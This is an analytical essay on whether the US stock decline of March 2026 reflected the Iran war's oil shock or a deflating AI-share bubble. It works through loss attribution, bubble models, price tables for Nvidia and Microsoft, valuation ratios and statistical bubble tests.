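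The trigger mainly determines when a fall happens, and the vulnerability mainly determines how large it is, but the full loss may require both. If it does, removing either one would prevent some of the same damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the war alone would have lowered share prices by 5%, fragility alone by 1%, and the two together by 9%. The war's share of the fall then depends on which cause is counted first. Counting the war first attributes 5 points to the war and 4 to fragility, while counting fragility first attributes 8 points to the war and 1 to fragility.

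Three of the nine points arise only when both causes are present. An analyst could average the two orders, giving 6.5 points to the war and 2.5 to fragility, but that division of the joint effect comes from the chosen rule, not from measurement. A claim that the war caused 60% of the fall is therefore unclear without a stated comparison.

The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how three different views could all fit the same 9% fall.

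| View | Loss from fragility without a war | Loss from the war in a sturdier market | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war caused nearly all of the fall | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| A fall was coming anyway | 6% | 2% | 9% |
| High valuations made the war's damage worse | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Oppenheimer's earlier work suggests that he expected little loss without a war. In his outlook for 2026, he wrote that a bear market without a recession would be unusual "even from elevated valuations", according to Goldman Sachs' *Global stocks are projected to return 11 percent in next 12 months* (2026). Hulbert's warning that a bubble was bursting implies a much larger loss, although he gave no figure.

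Comparison with past geopolitical shocks gives little support to the idea that high valuations made the S&P 500's fall much worse. Lichtenberg reported Oppenheimer's finding that the index's median fall after such shocks was about 6%, over 18 days. Between 27 February and 30 March 2026 it fell 7.8%. If the war had been a typical shock, high valuations might have added nearly 2 percentage points to the fall. But few geopolitical shocks remove 13% of the world's oil supply, and one that large might have caused a 7.8% fall even from ordinary valuations.

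AI may also have protected the market. In a mid-March note, Goldman said that the AI investment boom should offset the effect of a modestly weaker economy, according to Reuters. Goldman also warned in the note that the war added to the danger from high valuations. Without the AI boom, shares would probably have been cheaper when the war began, but the economy would have had less support. The market may not have been able to have the same investment without high valuations, because the investment helped to produce them.

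### How news can help investors sell together

Professional investors may keep their shares even when they know the market is overpriced. Abreu and Brunnermeier explained this in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) with a model in which prices rise above what companies are worth and professional investors discover it one after another, without knowing whether they noticed early or late. Overoptimistic investors buy whatever the first professionals sell, so the price collapses only after enough professionals have sold.

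Each professional investor wants to sell just before the crash, because selling too early means missing gains. They hold their shares until the chance of a crash, multiplied by the loss it would cause, equals the extra return from holding. If overpriced shares are beating safe bonds by 1.25 percentage points a month and a crash would cause a 25% loss, an investor should hold until the monthly chance of a crash reaches 5%.

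When the investors themselves end the bubble, it bursts once the overpriced part makes up this fraction of the share price:

(g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

In this formula, g − r is how much faster shares grow in value than safe bonds, κ is the fraction of professionals who must sell to burst the bubble, η is the time it takes for all professionals to notice the problem, and 1/λ is the average wait before shares become overpriced. Suppose g − r is 15% a year, half the professionals must sell, all of them have noticed after four years, and the average wait is ten years. The bubble then bursts when it makes up 27% of the price. If noticing takes eight years instead, the bubble reaches 49% of the price before it bursts. It can grow larger when investors notice it further apart in time, because they find it harder to sell together.

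A public event can solve that problem because investors see it at the same time and may each expect the others to sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier showed that such an event can burst a bubble even if it has no bearing on companies' profits. But if too few investors sell, the bubble survives. Those who sold learn that fewer investors had noticed the bubble than they feared, and they buy back their shares, which strengthens it for a time.

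In February 2026, fund managers behaved much like the professionals in the model. They ranked an AI bubble as the greatest risk to markets but held far more shares than usual. The attack on Iran was then a public event that could have led them to sell at the same time. On this view, the war could have lowered technology share prices by more than its effect on oil and interest rates justified.

But the model assumes that a bubble exists, so it cannot show that there was one in 2026. The war also gave investors good reasons to sell fairly priced shares. In the model, a bubble may burst after the news, survive an attempt to sell, or continue because investors ignore the news, so almost any path for share prices after February would be consistent with the model.

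### Telling internal crashes from external ones

Johansen and Sornette (2002), in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, tried to separate crashes that grew out of speculation from those that outside events caused. They first looked for runs of losses too large to fit the pattern of ordinary declines, ignoring small rebounds along the way. The dividing line was usually a fall of around 10 to 15%. They then checked whether prices before each crash had followed this curve:

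price = A + B(T − t)^z + C(T − t)^z cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the most likely date for the end of the bubble, and t is the current date. When z is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, the second term makes the price climb faster as T approaches. The third term adds swings that get shorter. In earlier crashes ω had averaged about 6.4, which makes each swing about 2.7 times shorter than the one before.

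Johansen and Sornette classified a crash as endogenous, meaning it came from within the market, if prices had followed the curve. Otherwise, they looked for a major event that might have caused the crash and classified it as exogenous. Of 49 extreme falls in shares, currencies, bonds and gold, they judged 25 endogenous and 22 exogenous, and linked the other two to Japan's long decline after 1990. The endogenous crashes included those of October 1929 and April 2000, and the exogenous ones included the fall after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940.

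The curve has seven adjustable values, so it could fit many price histories by chance. Sornette's later overview, *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, answered that he and Johansen had chosen the crashes by size, whether or not the curve fitted them. This reduces the risk that they picked only favourable cases. Their search for outside causes is less convincing, because someone who looks for important news near a large fall will usually find some.

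The US fall of March 2026 was too gradual for this test. The S&P 500 fell a little under 4% in its steepest run of losses that month, from 26 to 30 March, and the Nasdaq fell about 5% in its own steepest run. The S&P 500 was also almost flat from late October to late February, so it was not climbing ever faster before the war. That makes an internal crash less likely by Johansen and Sornette's standard, although they would need to fit the curve to be sure.

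They also found a crash like the one the combined view describes. The dollar's rise against the yen ended smoothly early in 1985, and the dollar crashed about six months later, apparently because it was falling against the German mark. Johansen and Sornette called this crash intermediate between the two types but listed it as a shock because prices had not followed their curve. The Nasdaq likewise peaked in October 2025 and drifted down for four months before the war.

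## What the timing and pattern of the losses show

The S&P 500 closed at 6,632 on 13 March, 346 points below its January record. It had lost 100 of those points, or 29%, by 27 February, the last close before the war. By 27 March the index was 610 points below its record, so the same 100 points made up only 16% of the fall. The case for blaming earlier weakness was therefore stronger in mid-March than at the end of the month.

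### The fall before and after 27 February

The table splits other falls at the same date. A figure above 100% means the price was higher on the later date than on the eve of the war.

| Index or share | Peak close | Close on 27 February | Fall before the war | Pre-war part of the fall to 13 March | Pre-war part of the fall to 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,978.60 | 6,878.88 | 1.4% | 29% | 16% |
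| Nasdaq Composite | 23,958.47 | 22,668.21 | 5.4% | 70% | 43% |
| Nvidia | $207.04 | $177.19 | 14.4% | 111% | 76% |
| Microsoft | $542.07 | $392.74 | 27.5% | Over 100% | 81% |
| Software fund | $117.08 | $81.57 | 30.3% | 121% (to 9 March) | 88% |

ConvexTrade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2025* gives Microsoft's peak, on 28 October, and its *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2026* gives the closes in February and late March. Microsoft's price on 13 March is uncertain. Fund Library's *Microsoft Corporation* (2026) gives $401.86 but shows no change on the day, so the figure may be the previous day's close.

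The software fund is the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, which closed at $117.08 on 27 October, according to Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2025). It may have closed higher on another day, but Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026) shows that it never traded above $117.99 in the year to 27 February, so using a different peak would hardly change the result. The 9 March price comes from AlphaQuery's *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026). The 27 March figure is the value of the fund's holdings per share, which is normally very close to the market price, and comes from finanzen.ch's *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF 1266338 / US4642875151* (2026).

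Between 16% and 88% of the fall up to 27 March came before the war, depending on which shares are measured. The S&P 500 has the lowest figure because gains in banks, energy and industrial companies had offset the technology companies' losses during the winter. When the war began, the index had barely fallen, while software shares had already lost 30%.

The portion of the losses that came before the war also depends on the starting date. The S&P 500 was slightly higher on 27 February than at the end of 2025, so all of its loss for the year to 27 March came during the war. Counting from the end of 2025 lowers the pre-war portion from 43% to 25% for the Nasdaq and from 81% to 72% for Microsoft. Microsoft's shares recovered a little after 27 March. They lost 23.4% over the whole first quarter, their worst start to a year since the company went public in 1986, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts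 That Defined US Markets in Q1* (2026). About 80% of that loss came before the war.

The Nasdaq peaked in October, but nearly nine-tenths of its pre-war loss came after 27 January. Microsoft's results, the software selloff and Nvidia's results all followed within a month of that date, so the timing fits the view that worries about AI caused the early part of the fall.

Dividing the losses by date shows when prices fell, but it would measure the effect of AI worries only if those worries had stopped on 27 February. If the Nasdaq had kept falling at its pace of the previous month, when it lost 4.8% in 22 trading days, it would have lost another 4.4% by 27 March, more than half of the 7.6% it did lose. At its average pace since 29 October, it would have lost only 1.3%. Neither figure is a forecast, because one month's fall is a poor guide to the next, but the difference between them shows how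 much the claim that shares were falling anyway depends on the period chosen.

### War fears in February and AI worries in March

The prospect of war may have caused some of February's losses. Brent rose from $67.57 on 27 January to $72.48 on 27 February as traders began to account for a possible conflict with Iran.

During the war, the S&P 500 lost about 13 points for each dollar that Brent gained up to 30 March. At that rate, the earlier $4.91 rise in oil would account for about 65 of the 100 points lost before the war. This is a rough upper limit and almost certainly too high, since it blames oil for every point the index lost in March. Bond prices also suggest that oil had a smaller effect. Morningstar reported that the ten-year government bond yield fell below 4% just before the war, to its lowest since September 2024. Investors who expected oil to push up inflation would have been selling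 bonds, which raises yields.

Worries about AI continued after the war began. On 27 March the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, closed more than 11% below its October peak, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026). In *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Stocks Keep Falling*, Vlastelica (2026) cited both AI spending and the war when explaining the steep losses at Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

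### Nvidia's one-day bear market

News reports put Nvidia in or near a bear market, a fall of at least 20% from a peak, in early February and again in late March. Reports could disagree about whether the same price met that threshold, because the fall can be measured from Nvidia's record close or from its intraday high, both set on 29 October 2025. Nvidia closed that day at $207.04 after trading as high as $212.19, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2025). The threshold is $165.63 measured from the close and $169.75 measured from the high.

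MEXC's *NVIDIA stock sinks into a bear market* (2026), a repost of a crypto.news article, makes the earlier claim. It dates the bear market to Thursday 5 February and puts the shares "roughly 20%" below their record highs. Closing prices do not support this. Nvidia's lowest close in February was $171.88, according to ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*. That was 17% below the record close and 19% below the highest price. The 20% figure must have been rounded up or measured from the highest price to a low during the day.

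| Nvidia's close | Price | Below record close | Below highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February low | $171.88 | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 27 February | $177.19 | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| 13 March | $180.25 | 12.9% | 15.1% |
| 26 March | $171.24 | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| 27 March | $167.52 | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 30 March | $165.17 | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 31 March | $174.40 | 15.8% | 17.8% |

Nvidia's shares recovered to $195.56 later in February, then lost more than 9% in the two days after the company's results. They rose a little during the first two weeks of the war. They closed at $180.25 on 13 March as investors waited for the company's technology conference, according to the International Business Times (2026).

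The later reports of a bear market in Nvidia had a better basis. Closing prices in TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) show that the stock ended 30 March 46 cents below the bear-market threshold, then rose 5.6% the next day to finish back above it. Measured from the highest intraday price instead of the record close, the bear market began on 27 March. Wallstreetcn's *NASDAQ-100 Officially Enters Correction Territory* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 18% from its peak that day, which matches the drop from the record close to a price partway through the session.

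Nvidia's October close remained its record until 24 April (GMT8 Press, *NVIDIA stock price closed at a record high*, 2026), so no later peak changes these figures.

Nvidia's lowest close of the war, on 30 March, was only 3.9% below its lowest close of February, when the selling was about AI and the Strait of Hormuz was open. The shares had regained a good deal between those two lows. Someone who bought at $195.56 on 25 February, the day before the two-day slump, would have lost 15.5% by 30 March, with about 60% of that loss coming before the war. The war's contribution looks small if the fall is measured from October and larger if it is measured from 25 February, but in both cases most of the loss came before the war.

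### Three kinds of bad news on 26 March

After the war began, it was hard to tell the cause of a loss from its date. On 26 March, for example, the S&P 500 fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, and investors had at least three reasons to sell.

The war was one cause of the losses. Iran had dismissed an American ceasefire proposal that Pakistan delivered, and thousands more US troops were approaching the region, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street falls to its worst drop since the Iran war* (2026). Brent crude rose 4.8%, and the ten-year bond yield rose from 4.33% to as high as 4.43%, a large move for one day.

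Some of the losses may have come from verdicts against Meta, which were unrelated to oil or data centres. In a case about social-media addiction, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable. The penalties were small relative to the companies' profits, but investors feared more lawsuits. Meta's and Alphabet's shares were fairly steady on the day of that verdict and fell sharply the next day, so it is harder to tell how much of the fall came from the verdicts and how much from the general selling.

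Investors were also selling shares in memory-chip companies, because Google had announced an advance that might let AI systems use less memory. Micron fell by roughly 20% and SanDisk by about 18% in the days after the announcement, according to BeInCrypto. Reports that OpenAI was scaling back its data-centre spending added to the selling. In October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to take 40% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and investors had counted on that demand to keep memory scarce. These losses built up over several days, so only part of them occurred on 26 March.

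The memory news is the clearest case of an AI worry in late March that was unrelated to the war. The worry was also narrow, because using memory more efficiently makes AI cheaper to run, which should help the companies that buy chips and may lead more people to use AI. Yet shares in Amazon, one of those buyers, fell 2% that day.

The selling appears to have been concentrated in the Magnificent Seven. They made up nearly 35% of the S&P 500, and the fund that tracks them fell 3.3%. A fall of that size would have taken about 1.2 percentage points off the index, with the other companies taking off about 0.6. The true figure for the seven was somewhat lower, because Apple rose 0.1% and weighs more in the index than in the fund. Still, the rest of the market lost only about 1% on a day when reporters blamed the losses chiefly on the war.

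Losses in foreign markets don't resolve the question either. South Korea's main index lost 3.2% and Germany's lost 1.5%. South Korea imports its energy and makes much of the world's supply of memory chips, so its loss fits both explanations. Japan also depends on imported oil, but the Nikkei 225 fell only 0.3%. This suggests that memory chips contributed to South Korea's larger fall, although comparing two markets on one day provides only weak evidence.

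### The first fortnight: who fell most

AI shares and the US market did better than most in the first fortnight of the March selloff. They should have fallen furthest if doubts about AI had driven the selloff from the start. LPL Financial took the figures below during the afternoon of 13 March, so they differ slightly from closing levels. The monthly column also includes the last two weeks before the war.

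| Market or US sector | Week to 13 March | Month to 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Developed markets outside North America | −1.7% | −7.3% |
| Emerging markets | −0.5% | −6.7% |
| Russell 2000 | −1.8% | −6.3% |
| S&P 500 | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.1% | −1.8% |
| Energy | +2.5% | +6.1% |
| Information technology | −0.6% | −1.7% |
| Financials | −3.1% | −5.2% |
| Industrials | −2.9% | −5.4% |
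| Materials | −1.4% | −7.6% |

The BIS attributed the heavier falls in Europe and Asia to their greater exposure to energy supply interruptions. AdviserVoice's *It's not just Iran* (2026) reports that shares in Norway, which exports oil, rose more than 6% after 27 February, while shares in Thailand, which imports oil, fell by nearly as much. Neither market depends much on AI companies, so a reassessment of data centres could hardly have caused the gap of about 12 percentage points between them.

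The same article compared the fall with the one after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Oil-sensitive American shares had done about as badly as they did then, but technology shares had done much better. So in the first weeks of the war, technology shares helped keep the S&P 500 from falling further.

The software fund in the earlier table gained 7.5% between 27 February and 9 March, after months as one of the market's worst performers. Chip shares did well in the second week because Oracle, which rents out computing power, reported good results. Its executives said that some customers would pay for chips in advance or bring their own, which eased worries about overspending. This good news about AI could have hidden some of the war's effect on technology shares.

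AdviserVoice offered another reason for the pattern. During February investors had built up large bets for and against particular industries, many connected with AI, and they closed them in March. Those who had bet against software shares, which had fallen in February, had to buy them back. Semiconductor and hardware shares, which had risen in February, fell worldwide after the war began. Financial companies took more off the world index than any other industry, partly because of the worries about private credit.

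That explanation weakens the regional evidence a little. European, Japanese and emerging markets had gained more than the United States before the war, so investors had more profits to take there. Emerging markets were still up 4.2% for the year on 13 March, while the S&P 500 was down 2.8%. Currencies may also explain part of the gap in losses, because analysts usually measure these foreign indexes in dollars, and the euro, yen and pound had all weakened. But closing old positions alone would not have lifted Norway's market and lowered Thailand's.

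### The second fortnight: technology falls behind

The pattern reversed after 13 March. Nvidia and Microsoft had been slightly above their pre-war prices, but then both fell much faster than the S&P 500.

| Price | 27 February to 13 March | 13 to 27 March | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude | +42% | +9% | +55% |
| S&P 500 | −3.6% | −4.0% | −7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.5% | −5.2% | −7.6% |
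| Nvidia | +1.7% | −7.1% | −5.5% |
| Microsoft | Slightly up | About −10% | −9.2% |
| Software fund | +7.5% (to 9 March) | −12.3% (from 9 March) | −5.7% |

By 27 March Microsoft was 34% and Meta 29% below their peaks, according to Wallstreetcn. But shares in small companies had nearly stopped falling. The Russell 2000 lost only a little over 1% between the afternoon of 13 March, when it was almost unchanged for the year, and 27 March, when it was down 1.3%.

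The losses in the last full week of March are the hardest to explain by oil alone. The Nasdaq fell 3.2% that week while the Russell 2000 rose 0.5%, according to the Associated Press. Brent moved up and down with news about the talks but ended the week only 38 cents higher, so oil gave investors little new reason to sell. A selloff caused only by expensive oil should also have hurt small American companies.

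S&P Global reported that the S&P 500, the Dow and the Russell 2000 each lost between 5.1% and 5.4% in March. The month's two fortnights were quite different, however. Nvidia lost less than the S&P 500 between 27 February and 27 March, but this comparison makes Nvidia look stronger than it was because it starts just after a two-day slump in its shares.

### Why late March does not settle the matter

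The war could have caused the late losses at technology companies by pushing up interest rates, even though those losses look like evidence for Hulbert's view. Higher rates hurt shares most when their value depends on profits far in the future. On 20 March, when hopes for a rate cut collapsed, the Nasdaq fell faster than the S&P 500.

The timing of the rise in yields fits this explanation poorly. LPL Financial estimated that US government bond yields had risen by roughly 0.3 percentage points by 13 March. The ten-year yield was up 0.46 points by 27 March, so about two-thirds of the increase came in the fortnight when technology shares were holding up. If a given rise in yields always reduced technology share prices by the same amount, they should have fallen more early in the month.

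But it need not do the same damage. In the opening days investors believed the war would be short, and a brief rise in rates barely affects a company's value. As the strait stayed closed, they had reason to expect high rates to last, and a further small increase could then have lowered prices much more. Good news from Oracle may also have delayed the fall. These defences of the interest-rate explanation are plausible, but they make it harder to test, because almost any sequence of losses can fit if investors can change their minds about how long rates will stay high.

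News about how well AI works should have moved software and chip shares in opposite directions, but both groups fell in late March. A common cause, such as interest rates or a general wish to hold less risk, is a simpler explanation than a changed opinion of AI. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft, which sells software and builds data centres, and so was exposed to both fears about AI.

### A comparison that could separate the two

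A better test would compare AI companies with other fast-growing companies that expect most of their profits in the future but depend little on AI, such as some medical device makers and consumer brands. Higher interest rates should hurt both groups, while doubts about AI spending should hurt only the AI companies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that between 13 and 27 March shares in ordinary companies fell 4%, shares in fast-growing companies outside AI fell 6%, and shares in AI companies fell 9%. Higher rates would likely have caused the extra 2 points that both fast-growing groups lost, and the remaining 3 points would be specific to AI. If AI shares had also fallen 6%, there would be no sign of a separate AI effect. Morningstar's figure for large growth companies, a loss of 12.8% in the first quarter, cannot replace these invented numbers because that group includes the AI giants.

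A researcher could make the comparison more exact with a regression, which estimates the effect of several influences at once. For each company, the equation would be:

return = a + b × market sensitivity + c × growth + d × AI exposure

Here market sensitivity is how strongly a company's share price usually moves when the whole market moves, growth is how far in the future its expected profits lie, and AI exposure is how much of its business depends on AI spending. The coefficients b, c and d measure the return associated with each influence when the other two stay the same. A d well below zero would mean AI companies lost more than their growth and market sensitivity could explain. Market sensitivity must be included because Nvidia tends to move more than the index on any news.

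The researcher would have to choose the companies and measure their characteristics using information from before 27 February, to avoid classing a company as an AI company because its shares had fallen. Software companies threatened by AI would need a separate group. It would also be sensible to run the test with and without Meta, because its 8% fall on 26 March would otherwise count as evidence about AI.

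The two fortnights also need separate estimates of d. If d were close to zero in the first and clearly negative in the second, the losses specific to AI companies would have begun only after mid-March. That would fit the memory-chip news and the reports about OpenAI. It could also fit a delayed effect of the war, such as concern about helium supplies or funding from the Gulf, so the researcher would still have to check whether the extra losses came on days with news about AI or about the strait.

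## Whether AI shares were in a bubble when the war began

Hulbert's evidence about momentum and correlation did not settle whether AI shares were in a bubble, with prices well above what expected profits could justify. Other evidence is mixed. Valuation ratios showed that US shares as a whole were very expensive in February 2026, but that the largest technology companies were less so. Statistical tests found explosive price growth in a few AI shares but gave conflicting results for the main indexes.

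### An expensive market with cheaper giants

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) was the measure that most resembled 2000. It divides the S&P 500 by its companies' average yearly profits over the past ten years, after inflation, so that a single boom or recession does not distort the result. The ratio was about 39 to 40 around the start of the war, compared with a peak of about 44 at the turn of 2000. By June it was above 40, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). Capital Economics calculated that the rise in this ratio accounted for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2023, and growth in ten-year average profits for the rest.

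The CAPE makes fast-growing companies look expensive, because it compares today's price with profits from when they were much smaller. Suppose two companies' shares both cost 25 times the latest year's profit. If the first company's profits have grown by 3% a year for a decade, its CAPE is 28. If the second's have grown by 10% a year, its CAPE is 37. An index in which technology companies have grown quickly will therefore have a higher CAPE than it used to, even if investors are no more optimistic.

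In early March the BIS found that price-earnings ratios based on more recent profits were also high for the broader US market, approaching those of the dot-com boom. But it found that the ratios of the biggest technology companies were comparatively low and had been falling, which differs from the usual picture of an AI bubble.

Valuations fell further during the war. In a note of 6 April, Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley calculated that the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio had dropped 18% from its six-month peak. He argued that falls of that size are rare outside recessions and periods when the Federal Reserve is raising rates aggressively, and he expected neither. According to *The AI trade is over* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Magnificent Seven traded at about 24 times expected profits. Makers of consumer staples such as food and soap traded at 22 times, although analysts expected the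 seven companies' profits to grow more than three times as fast.

Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs found much the same a day later. Technology shares had just had one of their worst periods relative to the world market since the early 1970s. They cost less relative to expected profits than shares in industrial companies.

A ratio of 24 makes a large bubble in those seven companies unlikely if the profit forecasts are right. But the figure dates from after most of the selloff, so it is weaker evidence about February, when the ratio was higher.

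### Why a falling ratio fits more than one story

Most of the 18% drop in the ratio of share prices to expected profits came from rising profit forecasts. If the ratio peaked in late October and reached its low on 30 March, share prices fell by about 8% in between, so forecasts must have risen by about 12%. Rising forecasts also caused most of the drop at Nvidia, whose ratio fell from the low 30s to about 20. If its ratio was 32 at the October record of $207.04, expected profit was $6.47 a share. At a ratio of 20 and the 31 March price of $174.40, expected profit was $8.72 a share, about a third more.

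David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, thought this might mean that the bubble had already burst without anyone noticing. That is plausible, because a bubble can shrink with little change in prices if profits catch up. But the numbers would look the same if investors had started to require a higher return.

Suppose a share costs $250 and analysts expect a profit of $10 per share, so the price is 25 times expected profit. Some months later they expect $11.20, but the price has fallen to $230, which lowers the ratio by 18% to 20.5. One explanation is that the share was only ever worth 20 times expected profit. If so, its justified value rose from $200 to $224, and the bubble, the excess of price over that value, shrank from $50 to $6.

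The other explanation does not require a bubble. If the company pays half its profit in dividends (D), the formula D/(r − g) gives a share price of $250 when r − g is 2%, and $230 when it is about 2.43%. A rise of 0.43 percentage points in the return that investors require (r) would account for the whole change, as would an equal drop in the long-run growth they expect (g), which analysts' forecasts for the next year do not capture.

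Government bond yields rose by 0.46 points in the first four weeks of the war, enough to explain a change of this size in technology companies' valuation ratios. But yields had been falling before the war, so higher interest rates cannot explain why the ratios were already dropping in the winter. Investors must have wanted a larger reward for the risk of holding these shares, become less hopeful about distant profits, or stopped paying a bubble premium, though valuation ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations.

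The profits used in these ratios may also have been temporary. Lichtenberg reports that analysts expected technology companies' earnings per share to grow by 44% in the first quarter of 2026, accounting for 87% of all earnings growth in the S&P 500. Goldman estimated that investment in AI infrastructure would account for about 40% of the index's earnings growth over the year. If that investment was excessive, the profits would not last, and the ratios made the shares look cheaper than they were. For example, if Nvidia's profit turned out 40% below the $8.72 in the calculation above, buyers at $174.40 would have paid 33 times profits, not 20.

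Other signs of the 2000 bubble were missing. Before the dot-com crash, roughly 500 US companies went public in a single year, as owners took advantage of high prices. Far fewer did in 2026, and technology companies' debts were still low by historical standards.

### Capital Economics' comparison with 2000

Capital Economics examined the question more often than most forecasters, and its conclusions depended heavily on the measure used. In October 2025 its economist John Higgins argued that rising profit forecasts supported the rally, and that forecasts were also rising outside big technology companies, according to Fortune (2025). After technology shares dropped later that autumn, Capital Economics' *Why we aren’t worried about US tech valuations* argued that valuations were less stretched than they seemed and that the rally might continue. By February 2026 Higgins was forecasting that a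 bubble would burst in 2027.

In the last full week of March, Higgins wrote that any bubble in the S&P 500 "has already burst", if judged by the relative valuation of technology shares. The extra amount investors paid for a dollar of technology profits had fallen sharply since the end of October, according to Tatananni's *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?*. Higgins told Fortune (2026) that his claim held only if a bubble was defined by stretched valuations.

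That supports Hulbert on one point. If there was a bubble in technology valuations, it began to deflate four months before the war. But it also suggests that much of the overvaluation had gone by the time the fighting started, and that the March selloff was the later part of a slow decline.

On 27 March the firm compared the market with 2000. The valuation of the S&P 500's information technology sector had converged with that of the rest of the index, as it had in the final months of the dot-com bubble, Roytburg reported. The firm doubted the parallel, however, because analysts' profit estimates for these companies were holding up even as their shares fell. It warned that a long war could push the S&P 500 down to 6,000, 14% below its January record, but it expected that the war would not derail AI investment and that valuations would recover later in the year.

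Profit estimates are worth checking, since a bust that ruins an industry should eventually lower them. But they lag, because analysts tend to cut their forecasts after customers have cut their orders. In March 2026 the hyperscalers were still increasing their orders. The firm's case against the comparison was therefore good evidence that AI companies' business had not yet weakened, but weaker evidence that it would not weaken later.

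By June, Higgins was warning that the market might be entering the last, euphoric phase of the AI rally. He based this on the CAPE of the whole index, whereas in March he had looked at the valuation gap between technology and other shares. Both assessments can be right if technology shares became cheaper relative to other shares while the market as a whole stayed expensive.

### What the standard test looks for

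Statistical tests avoid the argument about profits by looking only at the path of prices. The usual benchmark is a random walk, in which each month's price is last month's price plus an unpredictable change. In a bubble, buyers pay more because they expect further rises, so the higher the price gets, the faster it has to climb. The test estimates:

change in price = a + b × last month's price + random change

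Researchers usually use the logarithm of the price, so that equal changes represent equal percentages. In a random walk, b is zero. If b is above zero, price increases tend to get larger over time, and economists call the price explosive. With b at 0.03 a month, a share that rose by about 10% in one year would tend to rise by 14% in the next and 20% in the year after (in logarithmic terms). The most common version of the test, developed by the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, repeats the estimate over many stretches of time and keeps the strongest result. It signals a bubble if a random walk would produce a result that high in fewer than 5% or 10% of cases, depending on the threshold.

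In December 2025, BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) reported that, by this test, the S&P 500 and gold had both become explosive in recent months, the first time in at least 50 years that they had done so together. High readings had usually come before poor returns. According to the paper, however, the test does not show when a bubble will burst, and prices had sometimes taken a long time to fall.

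Gold's rally did end abruptly in late January. The S&P 500 only went flat, which could have been a peak or a pause.

### Dating bubbles share by share

Bubbles in a few stocks may not show up in an index that includes them. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for bubbles in the daily prices of the Magnificent Seven, the chip companies TSMC, Broadcom and Micron, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Palantir. They argued that an older version of the standard test signals bubbles too often because it assumes constant volatility. The volatility of AI shares varies greatly over time, and the older test can misclassify high volatility as explosive growth.

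The new test allows volatility to change. It dates the start of an episode from when the test statistic rises above a threshold and stays there for two calendar months, and the end from when the statistic falls below a second threshold and stays there for a month. The older test classed 11 of the 12 companies as explosive in 2022–2026, and the new one classed six.

| Company | Explosive episode in Sarkar and Wells |
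|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January to August 2024 in one estimate, November 2023 to September 2024 in another |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still going when the data end |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going when the data end |
| Micron | From October 2025, still going when the data end |
| Meta, Palantir, Broadcom, ASML | Brief or less persistent |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None sustained |
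| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |

Surprisingly, both sets of dates place the end of Nvidia's explosive phase more than a year before its record close in October 2025. The shares did not crash after the phase ended. If these dates are right, the company most closely associated with the AI boom was not in a bubble when the war began. However, the method allows only one episode per share, so it could have missed a second one in 2025.

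The table also allows a rough check of Hulbert's claim. If a bursting bubble had driven the selloff, the shares with continuing episodes should have fallen furthest, but among the Magnificent Seven they did not. By late March Microsoft, which had no sustained episode, was down by about a third from its peak, while Roytburg put Alphabet's fall at roughly 15%. Micron fits the claim better, since it lost about 20% within days of Google's announcement about memory. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but Microsoft's losses look more like investors reassessing its business than a bubble bursting.

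The evidence for individual episodes also varies in strength. Sarkar and Wells estimated how explosive each share was over the whole 2022–2026 period. For most companies, the range of plausible values included an ordinary random walk. Only Micron's range consisted entirely of explosive values. A random walk would also cross the threshold for the start of an episode about 10% of the time, so a researcher who tests 12 shares that follow random walks should expect about one false alarm.

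### False alarms from real technology

A more basic objection is that profits can also accelerate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, modelled a technology that raises dividend growth for some years as companies adopt it, after which the boost fades. Investors see this coming and pay for it in advance. The effect on the logarithm of the share price is:

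T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the extra dividend growth in each coming year, and ρ is a discount factor of about 0.97 for US shares. Before the extra growth arrives, each passing year brings all of it one year closer, so T grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3% a year. In the same model, a pure bubble must also grow by a factor of 1/ρ a year to keep investors willing to hold it. So for a time, price data alone cannot distinguish a bubble from justified excitement about a new technology.

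Chen and colleagues then simulated markets that contained such a technology but no bubble. The standard test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, gave them in 93% of the simulations that used share prices and in all of those that used the ratio of prices to dividends. This is a serious problem for using the test on AI shares, although the false alarm rate depends on how large a boost the simulation assumes.

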